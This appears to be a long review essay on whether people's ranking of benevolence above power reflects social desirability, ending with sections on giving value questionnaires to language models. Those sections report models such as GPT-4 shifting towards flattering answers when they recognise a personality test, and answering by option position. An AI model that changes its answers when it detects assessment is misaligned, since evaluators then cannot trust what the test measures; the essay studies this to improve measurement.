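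Later work on the dispute separates two kinds of desirable responding. Impression management is a conscious attempt to create a good public image, while self-deceptive enhancement is an honest but overly positive view of oneself. *The Relationship between Self-Report and Indirect Measures of Values* reports both, along with centred value scores, for 73 Italians who completed the 21-item PVQ.

| Value | Mean centred score | Correlation with impression management | Correlation with self-deceptive enhancement |
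|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 1.13 | 0.26 | −0.04 |
| Universalism | 0.56 | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Achievement | 0.02 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Power | −1.08 | −0.36 | 0.19 |

All four correlations with impression management are statistically significant, but none of the correlations with self-deceptive enhancement are. The two values at the top of the hierarchy correlate positively with impression management, which is what distortion would produce. The pattern also appears in centred scores, as expected if centring does not remove this kind of bias.

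The same participants completed reaction-time tests, which give people less opportunity to manage their image. The tests measured how readily each person associated importance with one value rather than another. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average was 0.006 for power against universalism and 0.011 for achievement against benevolence, so neither test showed a preference. Neither correlated significantly with impression management. These results seem to support the distortion view, but no test compared benevolence with power, and quick associations may not reflect considered priorities. Earlier reaction-time studies had conflicting results, with power and achievement ahead of universalism and benevolence in one, and universalism ahead of power in another.

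The correlations suggest that impression management explains only part of the hierarchy. The published means, standard deviations and correlations imply that the gap between benevolence and power is about 0.7 points wider for each extra point of impression management. The average gap is 2.2 points, and the expected gap for a person with the lowest impression management score in the sample is still about 0.8 points in favour of benevolence. This estimate is rough because the sample is small, and it cannot detect a bias that even the lowest scorers share.

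In *Value priorities and social desirability*, the 1997 study of Israelis and Finns, Schwartz and colleagues instead attributed similar correlations to a real concern for social harmony. Danioni and Barni (2021), in *Value priorities, impression management and self-deceptive enhancement*, reached the same conclusion after surveying 224 Italians with more than one value questionnaire. Impression management was more closely related to self-transcendence values such as benevolence, and to conservation values such as conformity, than to values with a personal focus, while self-deceptive enhancement had a different pattern.

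The items on impression management scales make this reading plausible. In one, respondents report whether they always obey the law, even when they are unlikely to get caught. Some people who say yes are lying, but others are conscientious and may also sincerely value harmony and other people's welfare.

Both interpretations predict that people who seek approval will rate benevolence higher and power lower, so self-direction is a better test between the two interpretations. Self-direction ranks near the top in most countries, so approval seekers should rate it higher if they copy the values of those around them. The harmony explanation predicts lower ratings, because independence can disturb harmony, and the 1997 results fitted that prediction. This is evidence against copying, but it does not rule out a separate tendency to exaggerate kindness and hide ambition.

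Schwartz's definition of values creates a deeper problem for matching statements on desirability. He defines values as the standards people use to judge whether actions, people and events are good. Raters presumably use those standards when they judge how desirable it is for an adult to help others, so their ratings partly measure how much they value benevolence.

In the extreme case, a statement's desirability rating would equal its average importance. Statements matched on desirability would then also be equally important on average, so neither statement in a pair would have an overall advantage. The results would show no hierarchy, even if every respondent answered honestly and the group strongly preferred benevolence to power.

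A matched value questionnaire is therefore more informative when a value keeps its lead than when the lead disappears. If people chose benevolence and power about equally often, social desirability might have produced the original hierarchy, or the matching might have cancelled a real preference. If they still chose benevolence much more often, even when its statements were dull and the power statements attractive, desirability would be a poor explanation for its lead.

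## Where people place benevolence and power in each format

None of the studies of adults discussed here used value statements matched on desirability, so we don't know whether benevolence would keep its lead if the statements were matched. Researchers have tested the simpler possibility that the order comes from the rating scale itself.

### Ratings and best-worst choices in the same panel

In the most direct test, Lee and colleagues randomly gave members of a Western Australian consumer panel either the SVS or the ten-value best-worst questionnaire. Because the two groups differed only by chance, any large difference between their hierarchies would have to come from the questionnaires. The table shows mean scores, with standard deviations in brackets, for the 202 people who took the SVS, which has a scale from −1 to 7, and the 404 who took the best-worst questionnaire, where scores run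 from −1 to +1.

| Value | Mean rating | Rank | Mean best-worst score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 4.51 (1.23) | 1 | 0.40 (0.37) | 1 |
| Self-direction | 4.36 (1.15) | 2= | 0.18 (0.36) | 2 |
| Universalism | 4.36 (1.34) | 2= | 0.13 (0.42) | 3= |
| Conformity | 4.36 (1.29) | 2= | 0.13 (0.41) | 3= |
| Security | 4.36 (1.10) | 2= | 0.06 (0.44) | 5 |
| Achievement | 4.14 (1.15) | 6 | −0.03 (0.44) | 7 |
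| Hedonism | 3.58 (1.48) | 7 | −0.02 (0.43) | 6 |
| Stimulation | 3.29 (1.49) | 8 | −0.09 (0.40) | 8 |
| Tradition | 2.97 (1.35) | 9 | −0.22 (0.43) | 9 |
| Power | 1.89 (1.22) | 10 | −0.55 (0.50) | 10 |

Benevolence is first and power last in both groups. For someone who saw each value six times, a benevolence score of 0.40 means choosing it as most important 2.4 more times than as least important. A power score of −0.55 means choosing it as least important 3.3 more times than as most important.

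The gap between benevolence and power is 2.62 points in the ratings, about a third of the scale's eight-point range. In the best-worst scores it is 0.95, nearly half of the two-point range. People leave much of the rating scale unused, whereas a best-worst score reaches −1 if someone always puts a value last, however slight the preference. The larger share therefore doesn't mean that people preferred benevolence more strongly when they had to choose.

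A fairer comparison divides each gap by how much people's scores vary. If the two values have standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂, the standardised gap is

difference between the means / √((*s*₁² + *s*₂²) / 2)

This gives 2.14 for the ratings and 2.16 for the best-worst scores, so by this measure the gap is almost the same in both formats.

The rest of the order hardly changed either, and the two columns of means correlate at 0.94. Achievement and hedonism swapped places, but only 0.01 separates them in the best-worst scores. The clearest change is among the four values that tied at 4.36 in the ratings. In the best-worst scores, self-direction leads security by 0.12, about four times the standard error of the difference. Universalism and conformity still tie, at 0.13.

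Benevolence's lead is also clearer in the best-worst scores than in the ratings. In the ratings it is only 0.15 points ahead of the four tied values, or about 0.12 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance in a sample of 202. In the best-worst scores it is 0.22 ahead of self-direction, or 0.6 standard deviations. Power's distance below tradition changed much less, from 0.84 standard deviations in the ratings to 0.71 in the best-worst scores. Forced choice therefore did not weaken benevolence's first place, which was less secure than power's last place in the cross-national ratings.

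The larger lead may not be due only to the response format, because the questionnaires also differed in content. People who completed the SVS rated each benevolence item separately, but "helpful, honest, forgiving" was a single best-worst option, so someone who values honesty but finds it hard to forgive had to judge all three together. The later experiment by Liang and colleagues found that this description made benevolence seem more important than its name alone did. The best-worst option for power also left out preserving one's public image, which is part of the SVS score.

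Each person answered only one of the two questionnaires, so the experiment shows that the group's order was stable, but not whether an individual would give the same order in both formats.

### Other samples and questionnaires

In a study by Sneddon and colleagues, 1,122 Australian dog and cat owners completed the BWVr. After the researchers combined its refined values into the ten basic values, benevolence averaged 0.45 in both groups, and power averaged −0.52 among dog owners and −0.54 among cat owners. Security ranked second in both groups, and achievement ranked second to last.

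The gap between benevolence and power is about three standard deviations in these samples, compared with two in the Western Australian panel. The scoring may explain part of the difference, because each value here is the average of two items, and averaging shrinks the standard deviations by evening out some of the random variation between people.

Smallenbroek and colleagues compared the order of values in three Dutch surveys, using centred ratings from people aged 25 to 67. One survey used the 21-item PVQ, another used an 11-item version, and the third used the words from Rokeach's survey, which people rated from 1 to 7 instead of ranking.

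| Sample | Country | Format | Benevolence | Power | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 202 consumer panel members | Australia | SVS ratings | 1st of 10 | 10th of 10 | Lee and colleagues |
| 404 consumer panel members | Australia | Best-worst, ten values | 1st of 10 | 10th of 10 | Lee and colleagues |
| 684 dog owners | Australia | Best-worst, BWVr | 1st of 10 | 10th of 10 | Sneddon and colleagues |
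| 438 cat owners | Australia | Best-worst, BWVr | 1st of 10 | 10th of 10 | Sneddon and colleagues |
| 1,321 adults | Netherlands | Centred ratings, 21-item PVQ | 1st of 10 | 10th of 10 | Smallenbroek and colleagues |
| 1,383 adults | Netherlands | Centred ratings, 11-item PVQ | 1st of 10 | 10th of 10 | Smallenbroek and colleagues |
| 3,651 adults | Netherlands | Centred ratings, Rokeach's words | 1st of 8 | Not measured | Smallenbroek and colleagues |

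The Dutch surveys show how much the choice of items can matter even when the response format stays the same. Self-direction ranked second on the 21-item PVQ but fifth on the other two questionnaires. The 21-item version includes a statement about being free and making one's own decisions, which had the highest average of all its items. The other two measured self-direction without such a statement. This three-place difference is as large as the biggest change of rank in the Australian experiment, where security went from a tie for second to fifth.

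Benevolence still ranked first despite such differences. Its score from Rokeach's words combined "honest", "forgiving", "helpful", "loving" and "open", while the 11-item PVQ had only one benevolence statement. The agreement is slightly weaker evidence than agreement among three separate surveys would be, because some people completed both of these questionnaires.

In paired comparisons, people weigh benevolence directly against power. *Computerized Paired Comparison of Values (CPCV)*, a 2012 working paper, describes a task in which 1,097 people in Germany, Brazil, Spain and Israel saw all 45 pairs of Schwartz's ten values and indicated how much more important one value in each pair was than the other. The scores agreed well enough with PVQ ratings to support the task as a measure of the same values. Bilsky and colleagues later found that paired comparisons also support Schwartz's theory of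 how values relate to one another. These results concern the structure of values, not where benevolence and power ranked.

Researchers have also adapted Schwartz's values into pictures and video clips for children who would struggle with a written questionnaire. In *Examining the consistency and coherence of values in young children*, Collins, Lee and colleagues used an animated version to study whether young children's values are consistent and coherent, which is a separate question from how children rank those values.

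Best-worst scaling doesn't automatically put benevolence first. In a later survey, the pet owners imagined their pet as a person and chose its most and least important values from versions of the ten values adapted for animals. Hedonism came first for both dogs (0.41) and cats (0.45), while benevolence came second for dogs (0.25) and fifth for cats (0.05).

Power still came last, at −0.54 for dogs and −0.42 for cats. Owners may have thought pets have little interest in power, or they may have been reluctant to attribute an unattractive motive to an animal they like.

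### How many people put power first

An average order need not be everyone's order. Lee and colleagues do not report how many people scored higher on power than on benevolence, but their means and standard deviations allow a rough estimate. The calculation starts with how much the gap between the two values varies from person to person. If *r* is the correlation between the values, the standard deviation of the gap is

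√(*s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2*r* × *s*₁ × *s*₂)

If *r* is zero, the standard deviation of the gaps is 1.73 points for the ratings, so the average gap of 2.62 is 1.51 standard deviations above zero. If the gaps also follow a bell curve, about 7% of people rated power above benevolence. The published results do not include *r*, so the table gives estimates for several possible values.

| Correlation between benevolence and power | Power above benevolence, ratings | Power above benevolence, best-worst |
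|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4% | 4% |
| 0 | 7% | 6% |
| −0.3 | 9% | 9% |
| −0.5 | 11% | 10% |

The two formats give almost the same estimate for any given correlation, but the correlation itself probably depends on the format. Lee and colleagues found that almost all the values correlated positively in the raw ratings, whereas the fixed total of best-worst scores pushes correlations down. The higher rows of the table may therefore suit the ratings better, and the lower rows the best-worst scores. If so, about twice as many people could put power above benevolence in forced choice as in the ratings, even though the group averages are equally far apart.

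These estimates could be too high, because random errors in people's answers widen the spread of scores, and some of those who appear to prefer power may really prefer benevolence. However, the best-worst scores for power do not follow a bell curve. Most are low, but a minority of people scored much higher than the rest, which suggests that the true share of people who prefer power is larger than the estimate.

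The same calculation for the dog owners gives 2% with a correlation of zero and 4% with a correlation of −0.5. Even at the highest of these estimates, about nine in ten people place benevolence at least as high as power.

Differences between people also look similar in the two formats. In *Schwartz Values Clusters and Tourists' Activities*, Lee, Soutar and colleagues analysed the answers of 400 Western Australian panel members, of whom 202 completed the SVS and 198 the best-worst questionnaire. When they used a statistical procedure to group people with similar values, both formats produced four groups, each with 19% to 29% of the respondents.

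In each format, two of the four groups leaned towards self-enhancement, the part of Schwartz's circle that contains power and achievement. One also leaned towards openness to change and the other towards conservation. The researchers had standardised the scores before comparing the groups, so a group that leans towards self-enhancement cares more about power than the average respondent, but it can still care more about benevolence than about power. The result therefore doesn't show that nearly half of the people put power first.

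*The Values of Only-Children* (Griffiths, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) used the BWVr to compare 266 Australian adults who had grown up without siblings with 2,819 who had siblings. Only-children gave more importance to power and less to benevolence. The difference was greatest among young people, and there was none among those over 62. Best-worst scaling can therefore detect differences in how much weight people give to these values, but here too, the difference is not evidence that only-children rank power above benevolence.

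### What the agreement between formats rules out

Acquiescence and habits in using a numerical scale do not create the average order. Best-worst scaling removes both, but the standardised gap hardly changed in the best-worst group. The order of Kohn's parental qualities was similarly stable when parents sorted them instead of rating them.

This agreement is much weaker evidence against social desirability, which can favour benevolence in either format. The similar gaps of 2.14 and 2.16 suggest that the same preference shapes both sets of answers, but people may be favouring what matters to them, what sounds good, or both.

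The statements in the BWVr differ greatly in how good they sound. Griffiths and colleagues quote a power statement, "Having the authority to get others to do what you want", and a benevolence statement, "Helping and caring for the wellbeing of those who are close". Choosing the power statement makes a respondent sound domineering, while few people would be embarrassed to choose the benevolence statement. The options in the ten-value version have a similar contrast.

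Correlations with other self-reports do not settle whether a wish to look good affects these answers. In *Associations Between Personal Values and Regulatory Focus*, Woltin and Sneddon used PVQ ratings and BWVr choices to study how values relate to promotion focus, which is concentrating on one's aspirations, and prevention focus, which is concentrating on one's obligations. Although the theory treats the two as independent, people with a stronger focus of either kind tended to give more importance to benevolence and less to power. A wish to look good could produce this pattern if people exaggerate both how well they pursue their aspirations and how seriously they take their duties. But Woltin and Sneddon had predicted the same pattern for the refined values without assuming this bias.

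A better test would randomly assign people to compare either ordinary pairs of benevolence and power statements or pairs matched on desirability. Desirability would be a likely cause of benevolence's lead if the lead were much smaller in the matched pairs and the researchers had checked that the matched statements measured the same values as well as the ordinary ones did.

Changing the format also cannot correct for who takes part. In the Australian project that Lake and colleagues analysed, 7,453 people completed the first values survey, and 2,875 of them completed the follow-up two years later. Those who stayed were older than those who dropped out, and they gave more importance to both benevolence items and less to both power items. People who value benevolence may therefore be overrepresented in long-running panels.

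This bias looks too small to explain the hierarchy. People who stayed in the panel and people who dropped out differed most on achievement, by about 0.36 standard deviations. They differed less on benevolence and power, whereas the average gap between these two values is two to three standard deviations. However, the comparison covers only people who had joined the panel, and those who never join could differ more.

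All the best-worst averages in the table come from Australia, and the format may matter more elsewhere. Lee and colleagues also randomly assigned people in the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea and China to ratings or best-worst scaling. In that study, they reported how values correlated with the benefits people seek from holidays, but not the average importance of each value. All the formats gave reasonable results in the United States and the United Kingdom.

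In South Korea and China, 10 of the 12 correlations were significant and in the expected direction when people used best-worst scaling for both values and benefits. Only 3 of 12 were significant when people rated either the values or the benefits. Using the same format for both may have contributed to the stronger result. The correlations involve openness to change and conservation, so they are not direct evidence about benevolence and power. But they make it risky to assume that changing the format would affect the hierarchy as little in South Korea or China as it did in Western Australia.

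## Giving comparative questionnaires to language models

Researchers can ask a language model ranking and best-worst questions in almost the same words they would use with a person. The model's answers are harder to interpret than a person's because one model can produce thousands of them, they can change with the layout or wording of the question, and the model's training data may have included the questionnaire.

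### Repeated runs are not separate people

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software then takes the most probable one or draws one at random. With random draws, the same model can give different answers to the same question. A setting called the temperature controls how much the draws vary.

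Treating 100 such runs as 100 respondents exaggerates the sample size. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that runs in fresh contexts, with no earlier conversation, may be independent draws from one model's range of answers, but they all share the same training and parameters. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls the mistake of counting runs as respondents pseudoreplication. It recommends treating comparisons between a handful of models as descriptions of those models only.

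Suppose a model chooses benevolence over power in 90% of runs. The standard error is 3 percentage points with 100 runs and 0.3 with 10,000. The extra runs give a more precise estimate of how the model answers this wording of the question, but don't show how it would answer a reworded one. The 90% is a share of the model's runs, not of any population.

### Agreement and position effects

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models in English, German and Polish and found that they do not simply share the human tendency to agree. In English they tended to answer "no", whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement, while German and Polish showed no clear pattern. Comparative formats remove both this tendency and acquiescence.

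The order of the options is a more serious problem. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the answer scale in half of its prompts, and average answers moved by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, apparently because the models tended to choose later options. A shift of that size would be a full point on the six-point PVQ scale. Centring would remove the shift if it affected every item equally. But in a comparative format the options are the values, so a model that tends to choose a certain position will choose whichever value is listed there more often.

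In many recent models, the order of the options has little effect. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) asked each model each question 33 times, using two orders. The answer never changed in 82.7% of question-model pairs. Being listed first raised an option's share by only about 2 percentage points. GPT-5-mini was an exception. It favoured the first option by 15.8 points when it restated its view in its own words, but the last option by 12.9 points in forced choice.

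Option order can also change answers to individual questions while having little effect on the average. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) rotated each question's options through all three positions. A single fixed order would have misstated the overall rate of "unknown" answers by only 0.21 percentage points, yet 7.8% of questions switched between "unknown" and a definite answer because of position alone. The cause is disputed. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews evidence that models favour particular labels, such as "A", more than particular positions.

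The usual remedy is counterbalancing, which means showing the options equally often in each order and averaging the results. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, show that this can make a model that ignores the options look neutral. They posed 18 value dilemmas, each with two options, to nine models. Each model answered each dilemma 40 times, with the labels A and B swapped in half of the runs. The researchers measured how firmly a model chose with the index

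average over the dilemmas of 2 × |*P* − 0.5|

where *P* is the share of runs in which the model chose a particular option. The index is 1 if the model always makes the same choice in each dilemma and 0 if it splits its choices evenly.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered "B" in 95% of runs, and its majority letter stayed the same in all 18 dilemmas after the labels were swapped, so its score of 0.06 is not evidence of near-perfect neutrality. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.34 and kept the same majority letter in 11 dilemmas. A model that chose at random would have the same majority letter in both orders in about 6 of the 18 dilemmas, so the 9 repetitions from Claude Sonnet 5 are not clear evidence of a fixed letter.

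These results depended heavily on how the researchers accessed the model and whether it could reason before answering. With reasoning, the number of dilemmas on which DeepSeek gave a fixed letter fell from 18 to 4, and its index rose to 0.63. For Opus, the number fell from 11 to 7 when the researchers used Anthropic's API instead of its subscription software, and to 4 when they also enabled reasoning. Opus also refused about 10% of questions through the API but none through the subscription software. Won and colleagues argue only that a fixed letter measures no value. They do not treat the answers given with reasoning as the models' true values.

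The same problem can arise in best-worst scaling. Because the BWVr shows each value once in each position, a model that always named the first item as most important and the last as least important would score every value zero. If it did this in a random half of the sets and answered the rest by content, its expected scores would be half what they would be if it answered every set by content. Benevolence might score 0.3 instead of 0.6, but the order of the values would not change.

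### When a model recognises a test

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches, each in a new session. As the batches grew from one question to twenty, GPT-4's scores moved towards the desirable end of all five traits. The average shift was 0.82 points on a five-point scale, or 1.20 standard deviations of human scores.

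One study concluded that models shift their answers when they infer that they are being assessed. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognised a personality survey from five of its items more than 90% of the time. When GPT-4 saw only one question, telling it that it was taking a personality survey shifted its answers about as much as asking five questions at once. Reversing the wording of every item reduced the shift to 0.54 standard deviations, so acquiescence cannot explain all of it.

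GPT-4's scores from single questions all lay between 2.87 and 3.64, near the midpoint of 3, so larger batches may have made its self-description less noncommittal as well as more flattering.

Later work supports the link with desirability but complicates it. Okada and colleagues, whose matched Big Five pairs reduced deliberate faking, suggest that models may drift towards desirable answers even when not asked to make a good impression. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models, one item at a time. A single component accounted for 47.1% of the variation between the models' questionnaire scores. Models towards one end of this component tended to endorse socially desirable statements, and models towards the other end statements about inner experience.

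PVQ portraits describe what a person wants and enjoys, so a model might rate a portrait low because it avoids claiming to want anything, rather than because the value matters little in its choices. Asking which value is most important partly avoids this problem, since all the options require a similar claim, but a model can still refuse to choose.

Models can also reproduce parts of the questionnaires and apply their scoring rules. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on four questionnaires, including a 40-item PVQ. The models matched the PVQ items to Schwartz's ten values with an average accuracy score of 0.91, compared with about 0.10 for guessing. They also filled in a missing keyword correctly for 57% of the items. When asked to produce a particular score, they missed it by an average of 0.35 points on the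 six-point scale, whereas random answers would miss by 2.17.

These results do not all show memorisation, because the instructions named the value and the target score, and a model could have produced the right answer from the item's text without having memorised it. When the models were asked to reproduce PVQ items from the item numbers alone, their versions were slightly less similar to the originals than the published value definitions were. A newly written questionnaire would not fully solve the problem, because a model that can identify what an item measures can adjust its answer without having memorised the wording.

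### A Q-sort for people and models

Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, gave the same Q-sort to 35 people and 12 models. Respondents sorted 140 moral statements, each labelled with one of Schwartz's nineteen refined values, by how far each is worth prioritising as a general moral principle. They had to fill nine columns, scored from −4 to +4, with 8, 12, 16, 20, 28, 20, 16, 12 and 8 statements.

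The 35 people sorted the 140 statements into nine columns themselves, which took a median of 44 minutes. They lived in 22 countries, but the researchers recruited them through personal networks, and 31 were under 35. The models ranked all the statements, and a program divided each ranking into the nine columns. Each model did this ten times at a temperature of 0 and ten times at 0.7, which produced 240 sorts across all the models.

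The table shows the average correlation between the column scores from a model's repeated runs.

| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 1.000 | 0.934 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.997 | 0.982 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.863 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.803 | 0.865 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.794 | 0.820 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.759 | 0.759 |
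| GPT-5.2 | 0.728 | 0.751 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.599 | 0.773 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.546 | 0.608 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.473 | 0.478 |

Most of the models gave different answers across runs even at a temperature of 0, which should in principle give the same answer every time. Sta​ble answers show that a procedure is repeatable, but not that the results reflect priorities. A model that copied out the statements in the order it received them would also score 1.000, if that order stayed the same.

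Rewording the prompt had a large effect on GPT-5.1, the only model that the researchers tested in this way. Its average orders under different wordings correlated at 0.10 at a temperature of 0 and at 0.30 at 0.7. Each average came from only three runs, so random variation must explain part of the disagreement. If single runs correlate at *r*, two averages of three runs from the same underlying order should correlate at

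3*r*/(1 + 2*r*)

GPT-5.1's rankings correlated at about 0.48 from run to run, which gives an expected correlation of 0.73 between wordings if wording has no effect. The observed correlations are far lower, so the wording probably changed the rankings. This is a serious problem for any claim about GPT-5.1's hierarchy based on a single prompt.

The models' orders also had little in common with the human ones. Zheng and colleagues found three main viewpoints among the people and compared each model's average order with all three. The correlation between a model and its closest human viewpoint had a median of only 0.14 and a maximum of 0.33. They also compared how the statements related to one another, using maps based on the variation between a model's runs. They could not do this for the two smaller Qwen models, whose runs did not vary enough.

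The appendices list every statement's position for each human viewpoint but not for the models, so the study doesn't show where models put benevolence and power. Averaging the human positions by value gives the following scores.

| Human viewpoint | Benevolence (26 statements) | Power (2 statements) | Tradition (10 statements) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by 22 people | −0.4 | −1.0 | 0.9 |
| Shared by 8 people | −1.0 | −2.5 | −0.6 |
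| Shared by 5 people | 0.2 | −3.0 | −0.3 |

Benevolence ranks above power in every viewpoint, but far from the top, and well below tradition in the largest group. The wording of the statements may explain much of its low ranking. One benevolence statement, that failing to comfort a close friend in deep distress is "a serious moral failure", scored −3, −3 and +4 in the three viewpoints. People can care a great deal about their friends and still reject such a harsh judgement.

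The evidence on power is even weaker. Both power statements concern social status, not wealth or giving orders. In one, wanting a higher status than others is acceptable "as long as it stays within fair rules", which makes the statement milder than the usual power items. A Q-sort comparing benevolence with power would need more power statements and less severe benevolence statements.

### One ordering or several

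Inconsistent answers may be more than random variation around a single hierarchy. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, using seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models compared every pair of items from lists of 50, judging which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city had more people, and which radioactive isotope had the longer half-life. The researchers presented each pair in four wordings and both orders, and repeated each combination.

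If a model's choices reflect one preference ranking plus random error, and it chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule more often than random error could explain, even when the wording and order stayed fixed. In the car dilemma, for example, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

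The researchers then fitted a model with up to five separate orderings. For each answer, it first draws one of the orderings at random. Within that ordering, the probability of choosing item *i* over item *j* is

*α*/2 + (1 − *α*) / (1 + exp(−(*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ⱼ)))

where *θ* is an item's score in that ordering and *α* is the chance that the answer is just a coin toss. The researchers fitted the model to some of the pairs and used it to predict choices on the rest. In most cases it predicted them at least as well as a single ordering did, and the largest gains came from the car dilemmas and the half-lives.

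In the car dilemmas, the effective number of orderings was 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B, 3.9 for GPT-OSS 20B and 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, compared with 2.6 for people. The DeepSeek-R1 14B figure is uncertain because it is close to the limit of five, and the method recovered simulated orderings reliably only up to four. Gemma 4 31B broke the consistency rule even though it had only one ordering, so multiple orderings do not explain every inconsistency.

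An ordering also doesn't have to represent a set of values. In the population task, DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third in two orderings but 41st in its main one, which looks like confusion about a fact. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently confirmed what the orderings represent, and that related errors across comparisons could produce a similar pattern.

None of the tasks used Schwartz's values, but the results are a reason not to assume a model has a single hierarchy. Suppose a model follows the order benevolence, security, power in 60% of its answers and the reverse order in the other 40%. On average it slightly prefers benevolence, yet every answer expresses a clear order. In a best-worst set of these three values, it would always give one of two opposite answers and never choose security as best or worst. A model with one weak preference would sometimes choose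 security. Researchers should therefore report the distribution of a model's answers as well as their average.

### A protocol for a best-worst values test

Language models can handle the best-worst format. In *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025), they made best-worst choices between historical texts. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) found that when models judge the values expressed in texts, rankings vary less than ratings across models and prompts. Both studies had models judge texts, so a test of a model's own priorities needs extra checks.

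The BWVr's 21 sets of five values are a suitable starting point. Each call to the model would present one set in a fresh context and ask which value is most important and which is least important. The table gives a workable design.

| Part of the design | Number |
|---|---|
| Sets of five statements | 21 |
| Orders, so that each statement takes every position once | 5 |
| Wordings of the instructions | 4 |
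| Honest and fake-good instructions | 2 |
| Runs of each combination | 5 |

The number of calls for one model is

21 × 5 × 4 × 2 × 5 = 4,200

This is equivalent to 200 completed questionnaires, although all come from one respondent. Each value would appear 500 times under each instruction.

Models favour different answer positions, so each statement needs to appear in all five. In questions with five options, *SCOPE* (2025) found that GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku favoured the fourth or last option, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned towards the middle. Five rotations put each statement in each position once. Using all 120 possible orders would also balance which statements come before others, but would take 100,800 calls. Labelling the options with random letters, as Chawla and colleagues did, would stop a preference for "A" from always favouring the same position.

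The rotations also show whether a model always picks the same position. Such a model will choose five different statements across the five orders, while a model that answers by content will choose the same statement each time. A model choosing at random would pick the same position in all five orders only once in 625 times, so a fixed position is much easier to distinguish from indifference here than in the two-option dilemmas.

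Researchers should keep the reasoning setting and the software constant, and count refusals separately. Won and colleagues found that their software had recorded letters from Claude Haiku 4.5's refusals as choices, which made the model seem to always choose the same letter on one dilemma. Researchers could also use another 21 calls, one for each set, to ask the model where the statements come from and check whether it recognises the questionnaire.

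The main result would be the gap between benevolence and power, calculated separately for each of the four wordings. A gap that is large in all four does not depend on one choice of words. If the gap varies greatly between wordings, thousands of extra runs will not make the average more trustworthy. Researchers should also check how often the model gives opposite answers to the same set, since this might indicate more than one ordering of values.

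People should answer the same sets as the models, with instructions as similar as possible. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) did this with short descriptions of situations, changing little for the models beyond telling them to reply with only a number. Each person could complete the 21 sets once, with a randomly assigned order, wording and honest or fake-good instruction. This gives 5 × 4 × 2 = 40 versions, so ten people per version would require 400 in total.

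The model would still see the 21 sets separately, whereas people see them all in a row. Another 200 calls could present the whole questionnaire at once, five times for each version. Comparing these answers with those from the separate sets would show whether the model's choices shift as the questionnaire gets longer, as GPT-4's ratings did.

The fake-good instruction asks the respondent to make a really good impression. If it widens the gap between benevolence and power, the statements leave room for flattering answers. If a model's gap stays the same, its honest answers may already be as flattering as it can make them, or it may not connect these values with making a good impression. If people's gap widens under the same instruction, the statements clearly differ in how good they sound, which makes it more likely that the model's honest answers were already flattering.

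## Where language models place benevolence and power

Most of the evidence on models' value hierarchies comes from centred ratings on Schwartz's questionnaires, which still contain any preference for flattering portraits.

### Centred ratings on the PVQ-RR

For *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values* (2024), Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues gave the chatbots Bard, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the PVQ-RR ten times each in August 2023. They asked each chatbot how well each portrait matched the personality its creators wanted it to have, then compared the centred scores with the medians of the 49 human groups.

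All four models gave more weight than people do to universalism, and less to power, achievement and face. All except GPT-3.5 also gave more weight to self-direction. Benevolence was above the human median in some models and below it in others, though a model below the median could still rank benevolence above its other values. The high ratings for universalism lower the other centred scores only slightly. Universalism has nine of the 57 items, so raising all nine ratings by a point lowers every other centred score by 0.16.

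Companies are unlikely to want a chatbot that values wealth or authority over others, so the low power scores may only show that the models can describe their developers' aims. As a check, Hadar-Shoval and colleagues gave the models a mental health dilemma with one option reflecting universalism and the other power, and every model chose the universalism option in all ten runs. But they used only one dilemma, and neither option reflected benevolence.

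Rozen and colleagues ran each of six models 300 times with each of five prompts, at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. For many combinations of model and prompt, the order of the nineteen values correlated above 0.8 with the human order. The main exception was GPT-4 with the plain prompt, which asked only how much each person described "is like you"; its correlation was very low. With this prompt, models tended either to give nearly the same answers in every run or to answer inconsistently on items for the same value.

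The other four prompts gave the model a person to play. One supplied a title and surname, and another, the value anchor prompt, described someone with a particular priority, such as "obeying all rules and laws". The table shows centred scores for these two prompts at a temperature of 0, with ranks among the nineteen values in brackets.

| | Caring, named people | Dominance, named people | Gap | Caring, value anchors | Dominance, value anchors | Gap |
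|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.66 (1=) | −2.82 (19) | 3.48 | 1.18 (2) | −2.14 (19) | 3.32 |
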